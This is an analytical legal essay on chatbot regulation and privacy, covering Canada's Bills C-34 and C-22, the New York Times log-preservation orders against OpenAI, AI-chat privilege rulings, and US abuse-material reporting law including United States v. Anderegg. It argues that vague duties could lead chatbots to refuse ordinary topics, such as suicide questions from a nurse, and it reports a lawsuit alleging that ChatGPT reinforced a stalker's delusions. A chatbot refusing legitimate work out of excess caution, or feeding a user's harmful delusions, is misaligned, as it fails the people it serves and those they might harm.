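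If the bill had been in force in June 2025, it would probably have changed less than its supporters might hope. Section 51 would have required ChatGPT to interrupt any conversation in which Van Rootselaar expressed an intention to kill. But by OpenAI's count, the chatbot had already suggested professional help to her hundreds of times. The company would still have been free not to call the police, though it would have had official guidelines to consult and a duty to disclose its own criteria.

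### Can a company obey section 51 without monitoring?

Under section 12, nothing in the bill requires an operator to search proactively for harmful content. The one exception is that regulations may require operators to use technology to block uploads of child sexual abuse material. This appears to rule out any duty to monitor.

However, section 12 protects operators only from having to search for "harmful content", which the bill defines as the seven kinds covered by section 49. An adult's statement that she wants to die does not clearly belong to any of them, yet section 51 requires a chatbot to respond to it.

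Hannaford argues that a system cannot reliably find every dangerous conversation without scrutinising all of them, and that Canadians would therefore be "watched" as they explored history, crime or mental health. He is right that software would have to process every message, but a language model already processes each message to answer it. Its developer can train it to stop and show a crisis line number when a user says she intends to kill herself, or the operator can run a small classifier on each message as it arrives.

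Neither method requires a person to read the conversation or a company to store it. Section 51 creates a duty to monitor, but software can carry it out. An operator that deletes every prompt as soon as the model has answered could, in principle, comply.

Other parts of the bill create pressure to keep records. Section 25 requires operators to keep the records needed to determine whether they are complying, and the safety plan must assess how well their measures work. A company could do much of this with test conversations written by its own staff and a simple count of interruptions. But it also has a reason to store the text of users' conversations. If a family complained that the chatbot had talked to their son about suicide for a month without ever interrupting, a company that had kept no text would struggle to show what happened, or that it had taken proper care, which is its defence against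 a penalty.

Section 114 suggests that the drafters expected some chats to reach the Commission. The Commission must keep these chats confidential if the operator had agreed with the user to do so, but it can still disclose them if it finds that disclosure is in the public interest. Section 41 requires social media companies to preserve violent content for a year after removing it, but the bill has no equivalent for chatbots. A separate bill, C-22, deals with metadata retention.

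False alarms would be common but would usually do little harm. Section 51 requires measures that cause an interruption whenever a user expresses one of these intentions, while sections 49 and 53 require only "adequate" measures. A cautious company would therefore set its software to react to almost anything. The classifier in the earlier example flagged about a million harmless users. Under section 51, each of them would see a phone number, which is much less serious than a visit from the police, although a person in distress might still stop confiding in a chatbot that kept interrupting her.

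Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* reports that Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, thinks a chatbot should have to end the conversation after pointing the user to help. Section 51 requires only an interruption. Ending the conversation might prevent a long exchange from getting worse, but it could also leave the user alone before they have agreed to call anybody.

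### Private conversations and pressure to report

Before the government introduced C-34, some politicians suggested extending its failed predecessor, Bill C-63, to chatbots. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist objected that C-63 was meant for posts that reach a wide audience, whereas usually only the user and the company can see a prompt. He compared prompts to text messages, emails and search queries, and argued that companies could hardly identify dangerous users without analysing private exchanges.

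Bill C-63 exempted private messages from its duties. Section 11 of C-34 keeps that exemption for social media and any other online services that cabinet adds, but not for chatbots. If a teenager tells a friend about a planned attack in a social network's private messages, the network has no duties under the bill for that conversation, but section 51 applies if he tells ChatGPT.

Geist's comparison is convincing for what the user types but less so for the chatbot's replies. A messaging company only carries what two people write to each other, while a chatbot company's own product writes the replies. Rules against encouraging suicide apply to those replies, and the company can test whether its product follows them without looking at anyone's chats.

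Geist preferred a law focused on transparency, which would make AI companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them, and section 58 is close to that. In his testimony to the committee on 1 December, he supported the duty to act responsibly but objected to how much the bill leaves undecided. Geist's *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026) counts 50 key decisions left for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to the Commission. For chatbots, the missing details include the number of users that makes a service regulated, so nobody can yet say which services smaller than ChatGPT the rules will cover.

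Hannaford predicts that unclear duties and large penalties will lead companies to retain, monitor and disclose more. Diab has the same concern about a legal duty to report, but the concern is weaker here because the bill does not penalize a company for not calling the police. The bigger risk is probably that chatbots become too cautious, since the bill does penalize a company that fails to prevent harmful output or to interrupt a crisis.

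The wording of the bill adds to that risk. Section 32, on social media, does not require measures that unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression, but the chatbot sections have no such limit. An operator could make its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide with a nurse or terrorism with a historian without violating those sections. Matt Hatfield of OpenMedia, a Canadian digital-rights group, told the committee that companies should have to assess how their safety measures affect users' privacy and expression, as Schuler reports in *OpenMedia to CHPC*. Adding that requirement to the safety plan would take little work and would reveal excessive caution.

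Other critics think the bill covers too little. The blog arcanistzed notes that the definition does not clearly include AI toys and robots, which people use through a device instead of a website or application. It proposes a broader category that would cover public AI systems however people access them.

Such a change could extend the law to models that run entirely on the owner's device. For example, a talking toy might contain its own small model and never connect to the internet. Its manufacturer could still train the model before sale to respond properly when a child talks about self-harm, so a rule like section 51 would make sense. But the manufacturer would never see the conversations, so it would have no referrals to report.

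### How two American states define the responsible party

California and New York already have companion chatbot laws that require a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025, and New York's law took effect the following month.

| Law | Who is responsible | What kind of chatbot | Minimum number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
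| Canada's Bill C-34 | Whoever operates a regulated service | Public, online and capable of simulating a relationship | Cabinet will set one, but can designate smaller services |
| California's SB 243 | Whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state | Capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship | None |
| New York's AI companion law | Whoever operates or provides an AI companion | Designed to simulate a sustained human relationship | None |

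California's law has no minimum number of users, which matters most to hobbyists. If a hobbyist puts a companion chatbot on a public server and one person in Los Angeles uses it, she appears to be an operator under that law, with the same basic duty to have a suicide protocol as a company with millions of users. An injured user can also sue for damages, whereas C-34 relies on a regulator. Under the Canadian bill, she would only have to answer questions about how many users she has.

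In practice, neither state law covers the laptop owner, because she does not offer the model to anyone else. The laws usually do not cover a company's internal assistant either. California excludes bots that a business uses only for purposes such as operations, productivity or internal research. New York similarly excludes tools designed and marketed mainly to improve efficiency or to help with research or technical problems.

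It is less clear that New York's law covers ChatGPT than that Canada's bill would, because OpenAI could argue that it designed and markets ChatGPT mainly as a tool for getting things done, not as a companion. That argument would not help OpenAI under C-34, and would help little under SB 243, because both depend on what a chatbot is capable of.

The crisis procedures in the state laws also cover only suicide and self-harm, while section 51 covers those and an intention to hurt other people. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but not how many times they contacted the police.

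None of the three laws clearly covers a developer that only publishes a model's weights. New York's comes closest because it uses the word "provides," and a developer does provide the model. But New York's definition of a companion depends on features such as remembering earlier conversations and asking users how they are feeling, which someone has to build into a program around the model. If a hobbyist builds that program and offers it to strangers, the hobbyist, not the developer, provides the companion.

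## The New York Times case and other demands for a host's chat logs

An operator that deletes every prompt could probably comply with Bill C-34, but a court can order a host to stop deleting. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including those users had asked it to delete. Newspapers wanted the conversations as evidence in a copyright lawsuit to which the users were not parties.

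### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and other news publishers have joined the litigation. They argue that ChatGPT's answers infringe their copyrights, so they want to see those answers. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI had been deleting many of the chat logs from its Free, Plus and Pro plans.

On 13 May Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" and to store it separately. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused on 16 May. Wang (2025) describes the company's two objections in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. OpenAI argued that the deleted chats were irrelevant because it already kept tens of billions of others and a few more would add nothing. It also argued that keeping them all was disproportionate, given the engineering work and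 the harm to users' privacy.

Wang replied with a hypothetical in which a user finds a way to get Times articles out of ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete his chats. If many users did this, the deleted chats would contain more evidence of copying than the rest, and a sample of the surviving chats would mislead the court. She is right that the sample could be skewed, but that alone doesn't justify keeping everything. Comparing a random selection of deleted chats with the others would have shown whether they differed. Wang invited both sides to suggest such a test, but left the full order in force in the meantime.

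District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June, according to Gülen's (2025) *NYT lawsuit forces OpenAI to keep 20M ChatGPT chats*. He suggested that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to retain data for legal proceedings, as *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports.

OpenAI's obligation to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) no longer requires OpenAI to keep requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, but OpenAI must keep everything else it had already set aside. It must also go on saving logs from accounts linked to about 90 websites that the publishers listed, wherever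 the users are. OpenAI may therefore still have a copy of a chat that a user in Ohio deleted in June 2025, but probably not of one deleted by a user in Paris that month.

### Handing over 20 million chats

Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a random sample of 20 million chats, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected again, but Stein upheld this order too, on 5 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, he accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but thought the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the publishers could do with the chats protected those interests.

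OpenAI relied on an earlier securities case about wiretapped phone calls. Stein rejected the comparison because ChatGPT's users, unlike people whose phones are tapped, "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company. They did, but to get answers, and few can have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read their chats.

The sample's small size was probably the strongest safeguard. Twenty million chats out of tens of billions is less than one in 500, so most users' conversations stayed with OpenAI. Removing names helps less when the content of a chat identifies someone, as a letter about a rare illness might. But in March 2026 Wang went beyond that sample and ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

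In July the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In early November both sides were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

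If the publishers sued the developer of an open-weight model instead, they could not get chats from people's laptops this way, because the developer would not have them. They could test the model themselves to see whether it reproduced their articles, but to learn what people had done with it, they would have to find the users and demand records from each of them.

Other plaintiffs seek a single user's chats. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him harass her. Within days a California judge told the company to give her lawyers his chats, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). She also alleges that OpenAI's software shut down his account in August 2025 under the label "Mass Casualty Weapons" and that a human reviewer restored it the next day. As in the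 Tumbler Ridge cases, the logs may be evidence against the host as well as the user.

### United States v. Heppner

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, learned in 2025 that federal prosecutors were investigating him. He used Claude to write reports on what he might argue in his defence, and later shared them with his lawyers. When FBI agents searched his home that November, they seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers said the documents were privileged, so prosecutors should not be allowed to read them.

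Judge Jed Rakoff disagreed in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), holding that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine applied. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit or prosecution, though Rakoff limits it to material that a lawyer prepared or requested. Only some of his reasons for rejecting these protections depend on Anthropic having received the text.

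| Rakoff's reason | Does it depend on Anthropic's receiving the text? | If Heppner had run a model on his own laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude is not a lawyer | No | Still true of any model |
| Anthropic's privacy policy lets it train on chats and disclose them, so they were not confidential | Yes | No company would have had the chats |
| His lawyers did not tell him to use Claude, which disclaims giving legal advice | No | Still true, unless the model made no such disclaimer |
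| By typing in what his lawyers had told him, he gave up any privilege in it | Yes | He would not have told anyone |
| The documents were not prepared at his lawyers' request and did not reflect their strategy | No | Still true |

If Heppner had used a model on his own laptop, he would probably still have lost the work-product argument before Rakoff, but his claim to attorney-client privilege would have been stronger than the table suggests. Rakoff distinguished the documents from confidential notes that a client writes for his lawyer, because Heppner had "first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third-party, Claude". A model on a laptop is a file, and typing into it is more like writing in a notebook. Rakoff did not decide that question, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists the use of a non-public AI tool among the points he left open.

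If Heppner had run the model on his own laptop, his lawyers would have had a better argument for stopping prosecutors from reading the documents, but the FBI would still have obtained them. Agents took them from his home and did not need Anthropic's help.

### The decisions that went the other way

On the day Rakoff announced his ruling, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case, ruling that the self-represented plaintiff did not have to hand over material she had prepared with ChatGPT. Patti described AI programs as "tools, not persons" and warned that the opposite rule would remove work-product protection from almost all modern drafting, according to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product*. In his view, a litigant loses the protection only by disclosing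 material to an opponent or in a way that makes an opponent likely to obtain it.

Courts in Colorado, Texas and New York followed. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes *Heppner* as the lone outlier and attributes the difference to its facts, since the criminal defendant had lawyers but used a consumer chatbot without telling them. The New York case, *Assini v. Hayward*, is the most relevant to hosts because the plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI directly. They wanted everything in the account that their opponent, who was representing himself, had used to draft his court papers. Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed the subpoena, comparing the use of ChatGPT to cloud storage, where a company's technical access to a file does not end the owner's protection.

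These courts disagree with Rakoff mainly about who can create work product, and they would still disagree if every litigant ran a model on a laptop. Only their disagreement about confidentiality concerns hosts. In the Colorado case, *Morgan v. V2X*, the court accepted that AI companies collect users' data but held that this "does not eliminate all expectations of privacy" (quoted in Mondaq's *Subpoena for AI Prompts of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied*). It also barred the parties from putting confidential material into a consumer AI tool unless the provider's contract forbade it to train on the data or disclose it. A model on a litigant's own machine would presumably satisfy that concern without a contract.

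Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's ruling flawed and argue that it would take privilege away from a defendant who used an AI translator. This is a good objection to the confidentiality reasoning, since a client who can't speak his lawyer's language has little choice but to use some translator. But even the more generous decisions protect only preparation for a lawsuit, so they would not protect the woman who asked a chatbot about her doctor's letter.

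### Do police need a warrant for prompts?

The Fourth Amendment to the American constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, limits how the government can obtain chat logs, whereas privilege concerns what prosecutors may read once they have them. Under the third-party doctrine, people have no constitutional privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) traces that wording to *Smith v. Maryland*, a 1979 decision. The Supreme Court has applied the doctrine to dialled telephone numbers and bank records. If courts applied it strictly to chatbots, the Fourth Amendment would not require a warrant for any prompt on a host's server.

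In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to a phone company's records of where a customer's phone had been. It reasoned that these records reveal far more than a list of dialed numbers, and that people do not really "share" them because they need a phone to take part in modern life.

In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had obtained about two hours of a robbery suspect's location data from Google, under a warrant for information about every phone near a credit union. The government argued that the suspect had chosen to switch on Google's location service, but the Court held that obtaining the data was still a search. It added that people reasonably regard emails, documents and photographs as their own even when Google stores them.

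Prompts seem at least as private as emails, and ChatGPT keeps them in a history that users treat as their own. The best counterargument is that a user deliberately writes each prompt to the service, while a phone transmits its location automatically. But people also write emails deliberately. The Court treated information as shared when a person wanted a third party to see or use it, and a chatbot user generally wants software to process her text, not an employee to read it. On this reasoning, courts should require a warrant for prompts.

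The Supreme Court has not decided that question, and lower courts may resist. The lawyer Fallon notes that before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on the doctrine for digital information.

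OpenAI already asks the police for a warrant before it releases conversations, so a ruling that the Fourth Amendment protects them would mainly turn a company policy into a legal right. The ruling would not have helped ChatGPT's users against The New York Times, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government and not private litigants.

To seize a laptop under a warrant, police have to identify the particular machine and go and get it, and the owner will usually notice. But a host can search its records without the user's knowledge, and police can have it look for suspects they have not yet identified. Google received 982 warrants for data on phones near a crime scene in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Police have also asked Google who entered particular search terms, and they could ask a chatbot company who had asked about a particular poison.

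Since July 2025, Google has stored location histories on users' own devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it can no longer answer warrants for such location searches. Self-hosting likewise keeps prompts on users' own machines, so the police can't search everyone's prompts at once, though they can still search an individual's laptop.

### Canada's Bill C-22

Bill C-22 would give Canadian authorities more ways to get data from companies, and could make companies keep data they now discard. It applies to an "electronic service provider", meaning anyone who provides an electronic service to people in Canada or does business there. An electronic service includes creating, storing, processing or making available information in electronic form. *Surveillance By Design* (Geist, 2026) reports that the public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, told senators the term was "deliberately broad",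 and that officials acknowledged it could cover AI services.

OpenAI clearly fits that definition. A hobbyist who lets strangers use a model on her home server apparently fits it too, because the definition sets no minimum number of users. A site that distributes open-weight models also makes information available electronically, so the government might seek its records of who downloaded what. The bill would not cover the chats of someone who runs a model only for herself, because she provides no service to anyone.

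Telecom, satellite and social media companies are the main targets, and Anandasangaree said that extending the rules to other platforms was not the immediate plan. But the minister could issue an order to any electronic service provider. A new kind of court order for subscriber information, which identifies the person behind an account, would cover all service providers.

Cabinet could also require providers by regulation to retain metadata for up to six months. Metadata is information about a communication other than its content, such as when and where someone sent it. If cabinet extended the rules to chatbots, a host that deleted every prompt immediately might still have to record who used the model and when. *Removing the Guardrails* (Geist, 2026) reports that officials have confirmed they want providers to keep some data that they don't collect or retain today. The Senate voted 38 to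 32 against Senator Colin Deacon's proposal to limit the requirement to data that providers already collect.

On 3 December 2026 the Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 6, with three abstentions. Earlier that day, senators defeated an amendment that would have stopped the government from using this part of the bill to make providers decrypt information or weaken encryption (Geist, 2026, *I Obviously Believe It Can*). The amendment's defeat matters to any host that designs its service so that it can't read prompts.

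The bill is not yet law, because the Senate made 11 amendments that the House of Commons must now consider. One would let cabinet impose an obligation by regulation only if it is satisfied that the obligation is necessary and proportionate. On 4 December the government gave notice that it would reject that test for regulations, including those on metadata, and keep it only for the minister's orders. It also wants to remove a requirement to publish an annual report on how often the authorities demand subscriber information. If the House agrees, the bill will go back to the Senate, which can accept the changes or insist on its own version.

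## United States v. Anderegg and the American duty to report child abuse material

Canada's Bill C-22 would make hosts keep records in case the authorities ask for them. American law already requires a host that learns of child sexual abuse material on its service to report it without being asked, although the host has no duty to look for such material.

In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors accuse a man of running an open-weight model on his own laptop at home to make illegal images. In August 2026, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects his keeping the images at home. The case concerns an image generator, Stable Diffusion, so not all of it applies to language models. But the reporting duty covers some conversations, and the court's reasoning about the home would apply to writing too.

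### Which companies must report

Section 2258A of Title 18, the main federal criminal code, requires a "provider" to report an apparent offence "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it (Counsel Stack, *Reporting requirements of providers*). The report goes to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) through its CyberTipline, and NCMEC makes it available to the police.

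According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, a provider that knowingly fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer. Providers do not have to monitor, scan or search their users' content. A provider that files a report must keep what it reported for a year.

Until 2018 the section applied to anyone who offered the public "an electronic communication service or a remote computing service", as Justia's *Reporting requirements of electronic communication service providers* shows. The U.S. Congress' *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018* (2018) replaced that phrase with "provider", which a neighbouring section defines by the same two kinds of service. An electronic communication service lets people send messages, and a remote computing service stores or processes data for the public.

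OpenAI seems to be the second kind, since it processes users' text on its own computers. However, both terms come from the Stored Communications Act, and in the Tumbler Ridge cases Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. If a court went further and held that ChatGPT is neither kind of service, OpenAI could argue that it has no legal duty to report, although it already submits many reports.

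The definition sets no minimum number of users, so a hobbyist who lets strangers use a model on her home server is probably a provider and would have to report any abuse material she came across. An employer whose server is open only to staff probably isn't a provider, because the public can't use the server. Someone who runs a model only for herself has no duty under the section, because she isn't providing a service.

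The duty to report depends on actual knowledge, so a host whose system is designed to prevent it from reading prompts will rarely have anything to report. For other hosts, the clearest evidence of knowledge is a match between an uploaded file and a known illegal image. A classifier's flag on a new image or a conversation is weaker evidence, and a company could argue that it had no actual knowledge until an employee reviewed the material.

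In 2024, Congress passed the REPORT Act, which extended the duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement (contacting a child online in order to commit a sexual offence). The duty now matters more for chatbots because neither offence requires an image. If a user tells a chatbot that he is arranging to meet a child for sex, and an employee reads it, the host probably has to report him.

Reports of child sex trafficking rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call*, which attributes the jump to the act. This gives some support to Diab's prediction that a legal duty would produce many more reports, even where the law does not require companies to search. But the increase does not show how many reports were mistaken, and some of the new ones presumably describe real crimes that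 companies previously did not report.

### Why the law does not order companies to search

Congress has a constitutional reason to let companies decide whether to search. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so a company that scans its own servers by choice doesn't need a warrant. But if the law forces a company to search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal safety rules.

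The best-known case about the CyberTipline is *United States v. Ackerman*, which the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit decided in 2016. AOL's software had found that one of four pictures attached to an email matched a known illegal image, and AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC. An analyst there opened the email and all four attachments without a warrant.

NCMEC is formally a private charity, but the court held that it was a governmental body, or at least the government's agent, partly because federal law gives it special duties and powers. Its analyst had therefore carried out a government search that went further than AOL's scan. The court did not fault the scan, which no law required. Ackerman's conviction still stood because the courts later found that NCMEC had acted in good faith.

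If Congress ordered every host to scan, defendants could argue that the scan was a warrantless government search. If they won, courts might exclude the evidence, and some offenders could go free. The argument depends on users having a constitutional privacy interest in their prompts, which they might not have under the third-party doctrine.

Courts might uphold such a law. The Supreme Court upheld the railway tests because they served safety. But a duty to scan conversations for crimes and report them looks more like the programme the Court rejected in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), in which a public hospital tested pregnant patients for drugs and gave the results to the police.

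Defendants have also challenged companies' voluntary scans. In *United States v. Blocker*, a man argued that Dropbox's alert to NCMEC made its search a government search. The court was sceptical, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026). That scepticism protects the current arrangement, in which companies can choose whether to search but have legal duties once they find abuse material.

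An American law that required OpenAI to scan every chat for planned shootings and report them to the police would face the same difficulty. A rule like section 51 of Canada's Bill C-34 would be easier to defend because software would interrupt the user without telling the police, so there would be little evidence for a court to exclude.

### What the number of reports measures

OpenAI made 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, more than eight times as many as Anthropic.

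These figures don't show the number of offenders, because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or file and counts later additions to a report separately. It reports requests as well as uploads, so the total can include attempts that produced nothing. More users or better detection would raise the number even if people's behaviour stayed the same.

The national figures are even easier to misread. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports of all kinds, including 1.5 million with some link to generative AI. Amazon submitted more than 1.1 million of those after scanning data it had collected for training AI models. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the remaining 400,000 or so.

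| What the AI-linked reports concerned | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | More than 1.1 million |
| AI played some part, but the report did not explain what | More than 200,000 |
| Users applying an AI tool to an existing illegal file | More than 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate illegal images | More than 30,000 |
| Other companies' training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made material | More than 7,000 |
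| Other uses, including chats | More than 3,000 |

Amazon's reports contained no information about an offender or victim that the police could act on. The company said the data came from outside sources and that it had no details about where the data originated, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

Part of the confusion comes from the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who interviewed AI companies and NCMEC, found that companies tick it for different reasons. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* quotes her conclusion that all 380,000 of Amazon's reports from the first half of 2025 matched images already known to investigators. None involved an AI-generated image, though many people had assumed they all did.

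A legal duty to report does not guarantee a useful report. NCMEC lists companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to work out where the offence happened. In 2025 the list included Amazon's AI division, the chatbot company Character Technologies and xAI. Reports from Amazon and xAI improved in early 2026.

None of these figures measures what people do with self-hosted models. In reports from 2023 to 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while the companies that sent the reports had labelled only about 11,000. Some of those files may have come from models on private computers, but NCMEC received them only because they reached an online service or somebody reported them.

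### The case against Steven Anderegg

Such a report led the police to investigate Steven Anderegg. The Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) sets out the allegations. In October 2023 Meta, which owns Instagram, reported that a user had sent apparently computer-generated images to a minor's account in a direct message. In other messages, the user had written that he made the images with Stable Diffusion. The police linked the account to Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home and laptop under a warrant.

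The government alleges that Anderegg had installed the model on the laptop. If so, no host could see his prompts, and Meta could learn of the images and report them only because he allegedly sent them through Instagram.

Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to someone under 16 and possessing them. All four charges rely on section 1466A of Title 18, which Congress passed in 2003. It applies even if the minor in the image does not exist, and the government concedes that the charged images show no real child.

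Anderegg asked the trial court to dismiss the possession charge under the First Amendment. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which police had found obscene films in a man's home. The Supreme Court held that a state may regulate obscenity in public but may not punish someone merely for possessing it at home. The Court wrote that the government has no business telling a man at home "what books he may read or what films he may watch".

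Two later decisions complicate that rule. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court let states punish people for possessing abuse images at home, because those images record the abuse of real children and buyers create a market for more. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban on virtual images, which are made without any real child. That ban also covered material that was not obscene. Anderegg's alleged images fall between these cases because they are both virtual and obscene.

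| Case | Material | May the government punish possession at home? |
|---|---|---|
| *Stanley* (1969) | Obscene films | No |
| *Osborne* (1990) | Images of real children | Yes |
| *Free Speech Coalition* (2002) | Virtual images that need not be obscene | No |
| *Anderegg* (2026) | Virtual images that are obscene | No, according to the Seventh Circuit |

In early 2025 Judge James Peterson of the federal court in western Wisconsin dismissed the possession charge and let the other three proceed. Prosecutors appealed on 3 March, according to Newser's *Appeal Asks Is Sex Abuse Material of Fake Kids Legal*. On 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld Peterson's decision.

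### Why the government lost the appeal

The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg had used interstate commerce. His computer had crossed state lines, and he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. Judge John Lee, writing for the Seventh Circuit, rejected this argument because the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and the charge still punished Anderegg for what he kept at home. Nearly all self-hosters download their models, so *Stanley* would hardly ever apply to them if a download were enough to remove the home's protection.

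The government also gave four reasons for banning possession of virtual images:

- Offenders can use them to groom children.
- They may make abuse seem normal to the people who view them.
- Banning them would shrink the market for images of real children.
- Investigators increasingly cannot tell virtual images from real ones, so they may waste time searching for children who do not exist, and guilty people may claim that their images are artificial.

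The Supreme Court had rejected versions of all four arguments in 2002. It left room for the government to show a much closer connection between virtual images and abuse, but Lee found that prosecutors had only repeated their old arguments. The fourth argument has nevertheless become much stronger, because anyone with a suitable laptop can now produce a convincing artificial photograph, which was hard to do in 2002. Lee acknowledged "some misgivings" about applying the old decision but said that only the Supreme Court could change it.

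In a separate opinion, which Judge Joshua Kolar joined, Lee mentioned an argument that the government had not made. Researchers have found images of real abuse in a major dataset used to train image generators. If developers or users want such images for training, making virtual images could increase demand for real ones, the kind of harm that justified the ban in *Osborne*. Lee thought there was too little evidence in this case to decide the point. The argument would be most convincing against a model that someone had deliberately trained on real images, and weaker against a general model whose developer had collected a few by accident.

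*7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), a post on the law blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court. In November, *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (Calvert, 2026) still called on the justices to clarify the law. For now the appeals court's ruling stands, and the other three charges remain.

### What a home user gains

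The ruling offers limited protection because anyone who generates an image at home also produces it, and the production charge against Anderegg still stands. The Seventh Circuit did not decide whether that charge is constitutional, because the government appealed only the dismissal of the possession charge. If the production charge is constitutional, prosecutors can usually charge a self-hoster with producing an image even when they can't charge him with possessing it. The Independent reports that Anderegg claimed a right to produce obscene material in his home as well as to possess it.

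The user of a hosted image generator is in a worse position because the host's software may detect the request and an employee may then report it. The legal defence is also weaker, since *Stanley* protects possession at home and the user's images may be stored on the host's server. When the host sends an image to the user's computer, the user also appears to receive it, which is a separate offence. In 2025 a man convicted of receiving obscene drawings argued that the law could not apply to images of fictional children. Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* shows that another federal appeals court disagreed, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity.

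So running a model at home can affect a user's constitutional rights as well as the chance that someone notices the images. But images that may be lawful to keep at home can still lead to a report if they reach a platform. In *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, Pfefferkorn predicts that platforms will report both virtual and real images without trying to separate them. That makes sense for a company that can be fined for failing to report and often can't tell whether the child in an image is real.

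Section 1466A covers only visual depictions, so a text-only story written with a language model cannot violate it. If the government tried to punish a man for keeping an obscene story that a model wrote on his laptop, he would have a good defence under *Stanley*, which mentions books and depends on where someone keeps the material.

This protection would not cover every conversation with a self-hosted model. *Stanley* protects the possession of obscene material, but a prompt about a planned shooting may be evidence of another crime, and police with a warrant could still seize it. The Court in *Stanley* also did not decide whether the government could require monitoring software on private computers, although its emphasis on freedom from intrusion at home would count against such a law.

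### Britain's offence of possessing the tool

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, by contrast, makes it a crime to possess the model itself if it was made or adapted to create child abuse images. Section 72, which adds the offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, also covers making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply such a model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

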